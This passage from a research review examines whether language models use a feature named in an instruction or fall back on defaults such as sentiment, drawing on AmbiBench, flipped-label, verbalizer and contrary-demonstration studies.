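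$$\Delta \operatorname{logit}(p) = \frac{\delta}{s}$$

The same $\delta$ would therefore produce a larger change in a dataset with more uniform margins. If $\delta$ was equal for reviews and comments, the spread for reviews would have to be a little less than half the spread for comments to produce 2.80 for reviews and 1.25 for comments, but nobody can check this from the published figures.

The starting figure is also uncertain. A score of 1.4% is only about 17 of the 1,200 test reviews, and the model's label may have matched length on some of those only because it misjudged the sentiment. If so, the model relied on length even less before the instruction, and the instruction's effect was larger than 2.80.

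### Whether models can tell how long a text is

Applying a 40-word cutoff requires only a rough word count. A model that estimates 30 words for a 25-word review still labels it correctly.

Models much smaller than GPT-3 pick up differences in length from demonstrations, even when the prompt doesn't mention length. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji filled prompts with the longest examples of one class and the shortest of the other. They tested five models with 2.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, mostly using sixteen demonstrations, and divided the test texts into six groups by length. The models did worse on texts whose length didn't match the demonstrations for their class, which shows that they had learned to associate length with the label.

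Schoch and Ji found that this loss of accuracy generally began at about eight demonstrations and grew with more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the classes was enough to cause it. They found no consistent trend with model size. Their prompts never asked the model to classify by length, and they measured a loss of accuracy rather than a choice between two features, so the results don't show how well such an instruction would work. But they are good evidence that language models can detect length.

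Schoch and Ji's results also seem to conflict with the GPT-3 results, in which length determined almost none of the labels for reviews until an instruction named it. The likely reason is that sentiment in reviews is easy to judge, while the two datasets that Schoch and Ji report most fully, one on entailment and one on paraphrases, are deliberately difficult, so relying on the intended feature helps a model less.

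Exact counting is harder, although current models do it well on simple lists. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on sequences of up to 20 items. The 2-billion-weight model counted them correctly 78% of the time, the 4-billion-weight model 96%, and the 9-billion-weight model 100%. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 counts lists of up to 317 items exactly, apart from a few slips. But the ability can depend on details as trivial as the separator between items. Another frontier model in that study could count repetitions of the letter "a" up to 89 when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

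Separate items in a list are easier for models to count than words in prose. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that when three smaller models (two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B) estimated the length of text they had written, their errors grew with the length of the text. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) reports much worse performance, with eleven models correctly counting the words in ten-word sentences less than 20% of the time on average. But the prompt asked for the number of "tokens", not words, so a model that reasonably gave the number of its own tokens would have been marked wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence that models can't count words.

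A wrong count doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) used a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activations, to predict how many common words were in a list. For a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the probe was right at least 85% of the time at every length except 12, where it was right 75% of the time. At some odd lengths, the model's own answers were right 25% of the time or less. The activations contained the count, but the model didn't use it properly in its answer. The same could have been true of word overlap in text-davinci-002, but testing this with a probe would have required access to the model's activations, which OpenAI did not offer.

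Other researchers think smaller models lack a proper representation of length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights to count the words in their own outputs as well as to meet length targets. Scores for following length instructions rose by about 21 points on average, 4.6 points more than with the best alternative training method. So learning to count seems to help, though most of the gain was possible without it.

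The wording of a length instruction can matter a great deal when current models write to a given length, though this is a different task from sorting texts by length. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and the models complied 49.5% of the time. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six of the models complied 89.4% of the time, which again suggests that rough judgements of length are much easier than exact ones.

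Moving the number to the end of the instruction reduced how often nine models gave the right length, from 54.9% with "Answer using exactly N words" to 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". This 18-point drop is about as large as the whole effect of the length instruction on reviews in the GPT-3 experiment, so a better wording might have made text-davinci-002 use length considerably more often.

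### The missing control

The missing measurement is $a$ in the formula above, the model's accuracy in applying a named feature when no default competes with it. Changing the demonstrations is not enough to remove the competing default. When Si and colleagues made sentiment fit only half the labels, the model still used length for just 23.9% of the reviews. The test texts themselves would need to have no clear sentiment. To measure $a$ for length, a researcher could use recipes or weather reports, with the same cutoff, instruction and labels as for the reviews. If the model sorted 95% of these texts correctly, its low score on reviews would be due almost entirely to sentiment, whereas a score of only 60% would mean that poor detection of length was a large part of the explanation.

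Word overlap needs a different control, because with any two sentences, the first either entails the second or doesn't. The control could instead use two lists of unrelated words and ask the model whether every word in the second list also occurs in the first. Entailment doesn't apply to such lists, so the model would have no entailment label to default to.

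## How do model size and instruction tuning change the effect?

In 2022 tests by Tamkin and colleagues, only large instruction-tuned models reliably used the feature named in the instruction. Large base models and small tuned models did poorly. This suggests that a model needed both size and tuning, although the models also differed in other ways. Later experiments suggest that the kind of tuning matters too.

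### The AmbiBench experiment

The test sentences come from AmbiBench, a set of templates with six features in three pairs. Every sentence has both features of one pair.

| Pair of features | Possible values | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and location | Human or animal; indoors or outdoors | The surveyor is in the lagoon. |
| Pronoun and leader | He or she; religious or secular | She is in the restaurant with the colonel. |
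| Noun and negation | Named person or common noun; negated or not | Serena Williams was not in the courtroom. |

Here is a prompt in the AmbiBench format that names the feature:

```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains a reference to a human and 'Y' otherwise.

The hound is in the prairie.
>Y
The critic is in the courtroom.
>X
The snake is in the theatre.
>
```

And here is the same prompt with the feature withheld:

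```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains a [category withheld] and 'Y' otherwise.

The hound is in the prairie.
>Y
The critic is in the courtroom.
>X
The snake is in the theatre.
>
```

The answer to the first prompt is Y, because a snake is not human. In the second, Y is correct if the hidden category is humans and X is correct if it is indoor locations, and there is no way to tell from the prompt which it is. So when the category is withheld, no strategy can be expected to average more than 50% over a pair of features. The odd phrase "[category withheld]" doesn't seem to matter, since davinci and text-davinci-002 did equally well when Tamkin and colleagues replaced it with the invented word "wug".

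The task is easier than it looks because the instruction that names the feature also states the whole rule, so a model that follows it doesn't need the demonstrations.

Tamkin and colleagues gave each model 720 prompts of each kind, enough to keep the standard error below two percentage points. They tested four OpenAI base models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest) and instruction-tuned models of the same names, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They also tested Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a base model from the company AI21, and T0++, a model tuned on a large collection of written task instructions. Babbage has 1.3 billion weights, curie 6.7 billion, T0++ 11 billion, davinci 175 billion and Jurassic-1 Jumbo 178 billion.

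When the feature was withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected. Some base models scored lower because they often answered with something other than X or Y. When the feature was named, people made no mistakes on five of the six features, and text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 did nearly as well as people. All the other models did fairly poorly.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
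|---|---|---|
| Smaller | ada, babbage, curie: poor | Tuned ada, babbage and curie; T0++: poor |
| Largest | davinci, Jurassic-1 Jumbo: poor | text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003: close to people |

Only the models that were both large and instruction-tuned succeeded, so Tamkin and colleagues conclude that neither size nor tuning was sufficient alone. Davinci and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which were large but not tuned, did not do well, and neither did T0++ or the tuned version of curie, which were smaller.

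Davinci's failure is the most informative one in the table. Jurassic-1 Jumbo often gave invalid answers when the feature was withheld, so it may have had trouble with the task format, but Tamkin and colleagues do not list davinci among the models with this problem. Si and colleagues also found that davinci hardly responded to the named feature, even though they used real texts and sixteen demonstrations instead of two.

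The evidence for the combination of large size and instruction tuning is weaker, because the only models that succeeded are two closely related ones from one company. Their results show that a large tuned model could use the named feature in 2022, but not that every model of that size with some form of instruction tuning would have.

### The human comparison

The human results come from small groups. Tamkin and colleagues recruited 51 people for the prompts that didn't name the feature and 33 for the prompts that did. (In the appendix, they call the larger group's instruction "unambiguous", almost certainly a slip for "uninformative".) Each person answered a single prompt by typing a letter, so nobody could learn from earlier prompts.

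The prompts were spread roughly evenly over the six features, so only five or six people saw each named feature. A single mistake could account for the result on the one feature where people were not perfect. A perfect score from six people is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true accuracy of only about 61%. Combining the five features with perfect scores gives a better estimate, since about 27 correct answers without a mistake suggest that people followed these instructions at least 90% of the time.

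The experiment shows that people were very good at this task, but it can't rank them precisely against text-davinci-003. People also received some help that the models did not. Before they started, a message told them to continue a pattern and that some information might be deliberately missing.

People did have one strong default. When the instruction did not name the feature, everyone whose prompt was scored on negation answered correctly, apparently because they sorted the sentences by negation rather than by whether the subject was a named person. The models showed no such preference.

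Only eight or nine people saw these prompts, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If eight people per feature had guessed, the chance of a perfect score on at least one of the six features would have been only about 2%. The proper-noun prompts provide another check, because with the category withheld they look just like the prompts scored on negation. People with this default should therefore have got nearly all the proper-noun prompts wrong.

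A rule that seems obvious to someone writing a prompt may not be the model's default. For example, a person who shows a model two sentences that differ in negation may not think to mention the negation.

### Other differences between the models

Tamkin and colleagues warn that OpenAI's tuned models may have differed from the base models in number of weights and training data, as well as in tuning. OpenAI had not released the tuned models' sizes, so the claim that "text-curie-001" was smaller than "text-davinci-002" is an inference from their names.

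A comparison of davinci with text-davinci-002 mixes the effect of instruction tuning with the effect of a different base model. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by tuning code-davinci-002, a model for writing computer code. The tuned version of davinci itself was text-davinci-001.

This also complicates the comparison between sizes, because the tuned version of curie and text-davinci-002 differ in base model as well as size. Results for text-davinci-001 would have helped to separate the two effects, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report any.

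Some evidence suggests that the base model mattered. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) replaced meaningful label words with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model could learn the labels only from the demonstrations. On two of their tasks, recognising entailment and detecting hate speech, code-davinci-001 did no better than chance, but code-davinci-002 scored at least 80%. So code-davinci-002 was already much better than code-davinci-001 at learning from a prompt before OpenAI tuned it into text-davinci-002.

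This doesn't show that code-davinci-002 would have used a named feature, because learning from demonstrations differs from following an instruction. But part of the difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 could easily have come from the base model. Wei and colleagues avoided comparing OpenAI's base and tuned models when they studied instruction tuning, because they couldn't tell whether tuning was the only difference.

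### Irrelevant instructions that worked just as well

An earlier experiment seems to show that the content of an instruction hardly matters. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) had models judge whether one text entails another. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two texts. Some included a sensible question about entailment, others a question about something else, such as whether the text was sports news, and others an unrelated sentence about making stock from bonito flakes.

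Given a few labelled examples, every model tested did about as well with the irrelevant sentence as with a proper instruction. The misleading questions also did not measurably hurt the largest GPT-3 model, which had sixteen examples in its prompt, and only the templates with no added text clearly did. Of these results, only the GPT-3 one concerns in-context learning, because the labelled examples changed the other models' weights.

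Webson and Pavlick's result conflicts with AmbiBench less than it seems to. Their examples were ordinary entailment problems with no rival feature deliberately built in, so the examples could identify the task without the instruction. In AmbiBench, the demonstrations fit two rules equally well, and only the instruction shows which one is intended. Tamkin and colleagues make the same point about the earlier experiment, and add that it did not include the newer models trained with human feedback.

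The results without examples are harder to dismiss. T0++, the tuned model that later did poorly on AmbiBench, scored 78% on entailment both when the template asked a proper entailment question and when it asked whether the text was grammatically correct. Almost all the texts were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored only 52.7%. T0++ seems to have defaulted to entailment when given two texts and a yes-or-no question, whatever the question was. This is very similar to labelling by sentiment after an instruction to label by length.

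Even so, T0++ was the only model in the study whose accuracy without examples differed significantly between proper instructions and every other kind of template. Its developers had tuned it on more datasets than the other two T0 models tested, so broader tuning may have made it more sensitive to instructions. When labelled examples were available, tuning seems to have had the opposite effect. Webson and Pavlick describe the tuned models in that setting as in some sense "too robust", because they were less sensitive to the instruction's meaning than untuned models of the same size.

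The answer words affected accuracy more than the question did. In one comparison, with a small model and 32 training examples, requiring "no" for entailment and "yes" for its absence reduced median accuracy by 22.2 points, a far larger effect than changing the kind of template had.

### Flipped labels in the demonstrations

Wei and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of model sizes and of base and tuned models. They used PaLM, a Google base model trained on the same data at three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion weights), and Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of each.

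The researchers reversed the labels in the demonstrations, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". The prompts had sixteen demonstrations per class and no instruction that named a feature. The researchers scored the models against the *original* labels, so a model that learned the reversal perfectly would score 0%, and a model that ignored it would keep its usual score.

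Small models mostly ignored reversed labels, while large ones tended to follow them. Text-davinci-002's average accuracy over six datasets fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. The accuracy of the GPT-3 base models, including davinci, fell no further than chance. Wei and colleagues count davinci as a small model for this reason, which makes the claim about size slightly circular. The PaLM results are better evidence because those models differ only in size.

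Instruction tuning had the opposite effect from what AmbiBench would suggest. When the labels were reversed, the untuned PaLM models' accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model followed the reversed labels more often than chance. Tuning did help when the labels had no prior meaning. With labels such as "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat the smallest PaLM model by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-weight PaLM. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning made the models better at learning new labels but strengthened their reliance on familiar meanings even more.

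Text-davinci-002 was instruction-tuned but still followed reversed labels on most test items, so the effect of tuning on Flan-PaLM does not hold for all instruction-tuned models.

Reversing a label is also easier for a model than changing the feature it uses. A model that learns to label praise "negative" is still sorting reviews by sentiment. In the punctuation test by Si and colleagues, text-davinci-002 kept sorting by sentiment even when half the demonstrations contradicted it. The same model could therefore learn reversed labels and still fail to switch to a different feature.

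The ability to follow reversed labels is not always desirable. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study, describes larger models as more sensitive to noise in the prompt than smaller ones. If a user mislabels several demonstrations by accident, a model that sticks to the usual meaning of the labels will give better answers.

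Results for smaller models since then are mixed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights on eight tasks and found that none could override the usual meaning of the labels, with a measured rate of exactly zero. Even guessing would match some reversed labels, so the measure is presumably stricter than ordinary accuracy.

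By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn reversed labels, including those with fewer than 1.5 billion weights, and that accuracy rose with more examples in the prompt. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of success. A model whose answers move towards the reversed labels has learned something from them, even if it still uses the usual meaning for most inputs. Neither result supports a fixed size below which models ignore the prompt.

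### Instructions that reverse the labels

An instruction can also reverse the labels, which is closer to what a user does when naming a feature. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) told models which word to output for each class and gave them no demonstrations. For a positive film review, the required word could be natural ("positive"), neutral ("foo") or reversed ("negative"). They tested four families of instruction-tuned models on nine datasets.

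With natural and neutral words, larger models generally did better, and the strongest OpenAI models did almost as well with "foo" as with "positive". With contrary words, the effect of size depended on the family:

| Model family | Sizes tested | Effect of size with contrary words |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 80 million to 11 billion weights | Accuracy fell, then rose |
| OPT-IML | 1.3 billion and 30 billion | Accuracy fell |
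| Vicuna | 7 billion and 13 billion | Accuracy rose |
| OpenAI models, from a tuned ada to GPT-4 | Mostly unpublished | Accuracy generally rose |

Flan-T5 and OPT-IML scored well below 50%, so they usually gave the word that matched the ordinary meaning. Even the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was 15.7 points less accurate with contrary words than with natural ones. ChatGPT was weaker than GPT-4 on most tasks, but its accuracy fell by only 11.8 points.

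In the hardest version, the instruction swapped the exact names of the classes. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT and GPT-4 performed about as well as random guessing on it, but this average combines very different results. On one set of film reviews, GPT-4 lost only 5 points when the instruction swapped "positive" and "negative", and ChatGPT gained a point, so both followed the instruction almost perfectly. On SICK, a set of entailment problems, GPT-4 lost 99 points and ChatGPT lost 96. Both must have ended near zero, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because they almost never followed the instruction.

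Li and colleagues suggest that entailment needs more reasoning, which leaves more room for error when the model must also swap the answer. In support of this, asking the models to think step by step helped a great deal on entailment and much less on sentiment. But the type of task doesn't fully explain the difference. Two of the datasets test whether sentences mean the same thing. GPT-4 and ChatGPT both handled the swap on one, but only GPT-4 handled it on the other.

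Like Flan-PaLM, the families that did worst with contrary words were tuned mainly on standard research datasets rewritten as instructions, where the label words nearly always have their normal meaning. OpenAI also trained its models on requests from its users, and Vicuna's developers used conversations between people and ChatGPT. Tuning on research datasets plausibly taught the models to recognise a familiar task and answer it in the usual way, while tuning on varied requests plausibly taught them to respond more to the wording. But the families also differ in their base models, so this comparison can't prove that explanation.

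Two studies from 2025 give this explanation some support. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* found that instruction-tuned models did better on tasks closer to those in their tuning data. Both base and tuned models did worse when generic tags replaced the meaningful ones that mark the parts of an input. A general ability to follow any prompt should have protected the tuned models from this drop.

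Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, reused the test by Li and colleagues on two Llama chat models with 7 billion and 8 billion weights. Further training on a common set of images and questions that never specified the form of the answer made the models worse at producing the required words. Training data that did specify the form tended to reduce this decline. Their score also penalised extra words, so some of the decline may reflect longer answers rather than wrong ones. Still, the number of weights stayed almost the same, so the main difference was the content of the training.

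The newest comparison of model sizes is Farajidizaji and Raina's 2026 test of Qwen3.5 models. Size helped, but all the models were instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from the test whether large base models would also have followed the instruction. For prompts whose demonstrations fit two rules, the evidence that naming the feature works only in models that are both large and instruction-tuned still comes from OpenAI's 2022 models.

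## Is naming the feature more effective than showing it?

Naming a feature did not help davinci, but showing it eight examples that fitted the alternative feature and not the default raised its use of that feature by 18.6 percentage points. Text-davinci-002 gained about as much from the instruction (24.2 points) as from the examples (21.1 points). Si and colleagues also tried two methods that combine naming with showing. One of them, a written explanation after every demonstration, worked better for text-davinci-002 than either approach alone.

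### The four methods

The sample lines below are for sorting reviews by length, where short reviews get the label 1. The reviews are invented, and the instruction is shortened from the real one.

| Method | Change to the basic prompt | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A statement of the rule at the top | Answer 1 for reviews of under 40 words and 0 for longer ones. |
| Label words | Words that hint at the feature replace 1 and 0 | Input: Best tacos in town. Length? short |
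| Explanation | A fixed sentence before each label | Input: Best tacos in town. The review is shorter than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 1. |
| Separating examples | Half the demonstrations fit only the intended feature | Input: Cold soup and a rude waiter. Label: 1 |

The last line separates the features because its review is short but negative, so the label 1 fits length but not sentiment. The explanations are templates, so every short review has the same one.

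For many features, a pair of label words is not informative enough, so Si and colleagues put a short question such as "Length?" or "Negation?" in front of it. Label words and explanations therefore often name the feature, as the instruction does, and only the separating examples show it without naming it. The instruction names the feature once at the top, while label words and explanations name it beside the labels in all sixteen demonstrations.

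Si and colleagues compared each method alone with the basic prompt. They report no result for an instruction followed by examples that separate the rules, which is what a careful user would probably write.

### Which method worked best

The next table gives the average gain in accuracy on the alternative feature, in percentage points. Without any help, average accuracy on that feature was 46.9% for davinci and 30.5% for text-davinci-002.

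| Method | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Explanation | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Separating examples | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The label-word averages don't quite match the feature-by-feature results in the paper's appendix, which give gains of 12.7 points for davinci and 25.3 for text-davinci-002. The other averages match the appendix to within a few tenths of a point.

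The instruction's small lead over separating examples in text-davinci-002 comes almost entirely from the toxicity data:

| Texts | No help | Instruction | Label words | Explanation | Separating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 2.7% | 38.9% | 35.5% | 48.3% | 39.6% |
| Comments | 54.1% | 77.0% | 72.2% | 86.5% | 68.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 33.9% | 56.9% | 57.2% | 61.5% | 55.8% |
| Questions | 26.6% | 36.7% | 55.7% | 53.1% | 35.2% |

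On the other three kinds of text, the instruction and the separating examples score within two points of each other. In the appendix's 18 rows for individual features, the instruction scores higher in nine and the separating examples in the other nine. So for this model, the one-sentence instruction worked about as well as eight separating examples.

Label words had very uneven results, and the words themselves seem to explain most of the variation. In eight of the 18 rows, the labels were "yes" and "no". Text-davinci-002 used the intended feature less than 40% of the time in seven of them. In nine rows, the labels described the feature's values, as "short" and "long" do, and the model used the feature at least 64% of the time in all but one. (The remaining row averages one pair of each type.)

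One likely reason is that "yes" and "no" also fit the default feature. For the question-answering data, Si and colleagues used the same words when they wanted the model to answer the question. When a prompt asks "Overlap?" and offers "yes" and "no", the model can still answer the original question instead.

Explanations may be better than their average suggests. On comments, text-davinci-002 used the intended feature at least 87% of the time in every row except capitals, where it scored 52.0%. In the appendix, the explanation for a comment without a capitalised word says that the comment contains one. If the real prompts had the same error, both labels came with the same explanation, so we would expect a score near 50%.

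When the feature was the source of a review, however, explanations reached only 73.6%, while the other three methods all reached about 99%.

### Why eight examples should have been enough

In ordinary machine learning, labelled examples are the only evidence about the task, and a sentence of instructions has no effect. Eight examples whose labels fit length and contradict sentiment should be enough to show that length is the feature to use.

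Suppose a learner considers only those two rules and expects a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels to be wrong. Each separating example multiplies the odds in favour of length by $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. After $k$ of them,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}$$

The other eight demonstrations fit both rules and leave the odds unchanged. Without help, text-davinci-002 used sentiment on 98.6% of the reviews. This corresponds only roughly to odds of 70 to 1 against length, because a share of labels is not a degree of belief. Even if a learner expected three labels in ten to be wrong, the eight demonstrations that fit only length would multiply its odds in favour of length by $(7/3)^8$, or about 880, bringing them to more than 12 to 1. But text-davinci-002 used length for only 23.9% of the test reviews.

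Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a task the model already knows, and not just by learning the relation between inputs and labels. If so, reviews followed by 1 or 0 would look like sentiment classification even when some of the labels are odd, but an instruction or a label word such as "movie" could immediately identify another familiar task. This fits the results for the source of a review, where separating examples worked as well as anything else, since sorting texts by subject is a common task. For the less common task of sorting texts by punctuation mark, the examples raised text-davinci-002's score only from 0.9% to 2.0%.

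Davinci's results show that recognition can't be the full explanation. At first, davinci used length on 1.6% of reviews, about as rarely as text-davinci-002, but the separating examples raised this to 64.8%. They also raised its use of punctuation from 1.7% to 26.9%. A model can therefore learn an unusual rule from these examples. Text-davinci-002's weak response may come from its instruction tuning or its different base model.

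Examples also influence a model much more when it has no familiar task to fall back on. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four small open models tasks they could only guess at without demonstrations, such as working out which arithmetic operation a set of solved problems used. The researchers then changed one demonstration to follow a different rule.

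That single example reduced accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, even when seven other examples followed the correct rule. When it turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the changed rule 81% of the time in one model and 71% in another. The models often adopted a rule that only one example supported, rather than simply being confused by the inconsistency.

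### Learning the feature from up to twenty examples

One extra example was also enough in the cloud-storage case. Tamkin and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 sometimes chose a region outside Japan for people with American, Greek or Indian names. After one more demonstration that placed such a person's storage in Japan, the model chose Japan almost every time for other names of the same national origin.

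A more systematic test used AmbiBench sentences with instructions that didn't name the category. A model or person labelled twenty sentences in turn and saw the correct answer after each one. The two features varied independently, so only some sentences showed which one determined the label. Each model completed 720 such series. The 96 human participants completed one each, with 16 people per feature.

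After the first labelled sentence, each new one has an even chance of separating the two features. The probability that the task is still ambiguous after $n$ examples is therefore

$$P(\text{ambiguous}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

The chance that the examples have not yet separated the features is one in 16 after five examples and one in 512 after ten. Tamkin and colleagues compared people and models with an ideal Bayesian learner that guesses until the examples separate the features and then makes no mistakes. These odds imply that it would average 75% accuracy on the next sentence after two examples and about 97% after five.

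That standard is slightly lenient. Even before the examples separate the features, half of the new sentences get the same label under both rules, so a learner that took this into account would score 87.5% after two examples.

All the models did much worse than the ideal learner. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did best, and text-davinci-002 was significantly more accurate than the human participants. The participants did about as well as the base models Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie. Curie did reliably better than the much larger davinci. Instruction tuning made the curie-sized model worse and the davinci-sized one much better, so neither size nor tuning had a consistent effect. By the end of the series, even the smallest models gave valid answers, so formatting problems don't fully explain their errors.

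Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best result superhuman, because people may have become tired or distracted over twenty sentences. The ideal learner also has an advantage over people and models because it starts with the two candidate features. People and models have to find them among everything else that varies between sentences, such as a person's profession or the type of building.

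Naming the feature helped people more than showing them examples. They were almost perfect when told the feature and shown only two demonstrations. The opposite was true of Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie, which did poorly with the name but matched people when given only examples. These models' results agree with davinci's in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

A model can also use a feature without being able to name it. After the twenty examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 what the withheld category was. The models sometimes gave the right answer for religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other features even though they labelled the sentences well. A user therefore can't rely on such a model's description to check which rule it has learned.

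### When the examples contradict the instruction

Demonstrations that contradict the instruction give an ideal learner reason to doubt it, but underspecified ones don't, however many the prompt contains. If the user asks for topic but the demonstrations follow sentiment whenever the two would give different labels, each of those examples is evidence against the instruction.

Early models handled this kind of conflict badly. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a test in which models were told to break a repeating pattern. Among the larger models, only two versions of GPT-4 and a tuned version of GPT-3 ever succeeded. The smallest models in most families did slightly better than the larger ones, possibly because they were worse at picking up the pattern.

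Camassa and Shiller measured how many contrary examples it takes before more recent models stop following an instruction. The user first asks for a certain kind of answer to every question. The conversation then contains between 1 and 50 prewritten replies in which the assistant does something else. Finally, the user asks a new question, and the model writes its own reply.

In five of the tests, the required answer was a fixed phrase. For example, the user asked for "USA" after the earlier replies had all been "EU". In another eight, the model had to write a full answer, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French. Each test used 35 sets of questions at each of twelve conversation lengths.

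The table gives the average rate of following the instruction over all twelve lengths, and the number of contrary replies at which the rate first fell to 50% or lower.

| Model | Fixed phrase: average | Fixed phrase: falls to 50% at | Full answer: average | Full answer: falls to 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
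| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

When the contrary replies were fixed phrases, nine of the thirteen models followed the instruction 50% of the time or less by the third reply. (The paper's text implies seven, but its table gives nine.) Camassa and Shiller call the shift from instruction to pattern universal, though Llama 3.3 still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 contrary fixed phrases. They can't explain why the two Llama models did so well. General ability doesn't explain it, since scores on a test of difficult science questions had no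 significant correlation with following the instruction.

The results behind these averages also varied widely between instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time, but followed the reverse instructions only 6% of the time. As with sentiment and punctuation, an instruction works far better when it matches what the model already tends to do. Most of the other models had a much smaller gap or none.

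All the models except the two Llamas were harder to sway when the earlier replies were full answers than when they were fixed phrases. Two follow-up tests on three models suggest that the variety of the earlier replies matters more than whether the task requires attention to the question. When the models had to classify each question in a single word, they were about as easy to sway as with fixed phrases. When they had to write a few sentences on a set topic and ignore the question, they resisted at least as well as in the other full-answer tests. Models are therefore likely to be easier to sway in classification prompts, where the answers are usually single words or digits.

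With instruction tuning alone, OLMo 3.1 followed the instruction 43% of the time after one reply that used a fixed phrase contrary to it. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses raised this to 85%, but the rate still fell to zero by the time there were sixteen such replies. A final stage of reinforcement learning brought no further improvement.

A single ordinary sentence can undo an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a Qwen model with 14 billion weights to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". The model then tended to put "letter" where "mouse" would normally go. When a sentence using "mouse" in its usual sense came between the instruction and the test, the model went back to preferring "mouse". Without the instruction, the same kind of sentence had almost no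 effect.

Letting a model reason before it answers helped greatly in the two cases Camassa and Shiller tested. On fixed phrases, GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% (its score without reasoning is 10% in the main results) and Hermes-4 from 2% to 68%. The remaining failures varied. In one of Hermes-4's reasoning traces, the model concluded that it should answer "USA" from then on, and then answered "EU".

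In another case, after 43 French translations, the model treated the user's request for Russian as a probable mistake and answered in French. That guess was not unreasonable, since the user had accepted the earlier French replies without complaint.

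## Does a familiar meaning still intrude after the prompt redefines it?

A prompt can redefine a familiar word, for example by stating that "doctor" means "forest" in one document. Unlike in the two-feature test, the stated rule contradicts something the model learned in training, and the prompt needs no demonstrations. If the old meaning still influences the model, a default can persist even after the prompt explicitly replaces it.

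Redefinition experiments cover much newer models than GPT-3, including a few close to the most capable of their time, but they are only indirect evidence about naming a feature. A redefinition is harder to follow because the model has to set aside a well-established meaning, whereas a named feature already fits every example, but it is also easier because no series of examples supports the familiar meaning.

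### A pull on probabilities

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measured the influence of the old meaning with a design based on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

In one test item, the prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The target, "forest", fits the new definition, while the distractor, "hospital", fits the usual meaning. A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a bland word such as "class" in both the definition and the question. The target and distractor stay the same, so the two prompts differ only in whether the redefined word has a familiar association with "hospital".

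The score for a prompt $x$ compares the probabilities of the two answers:

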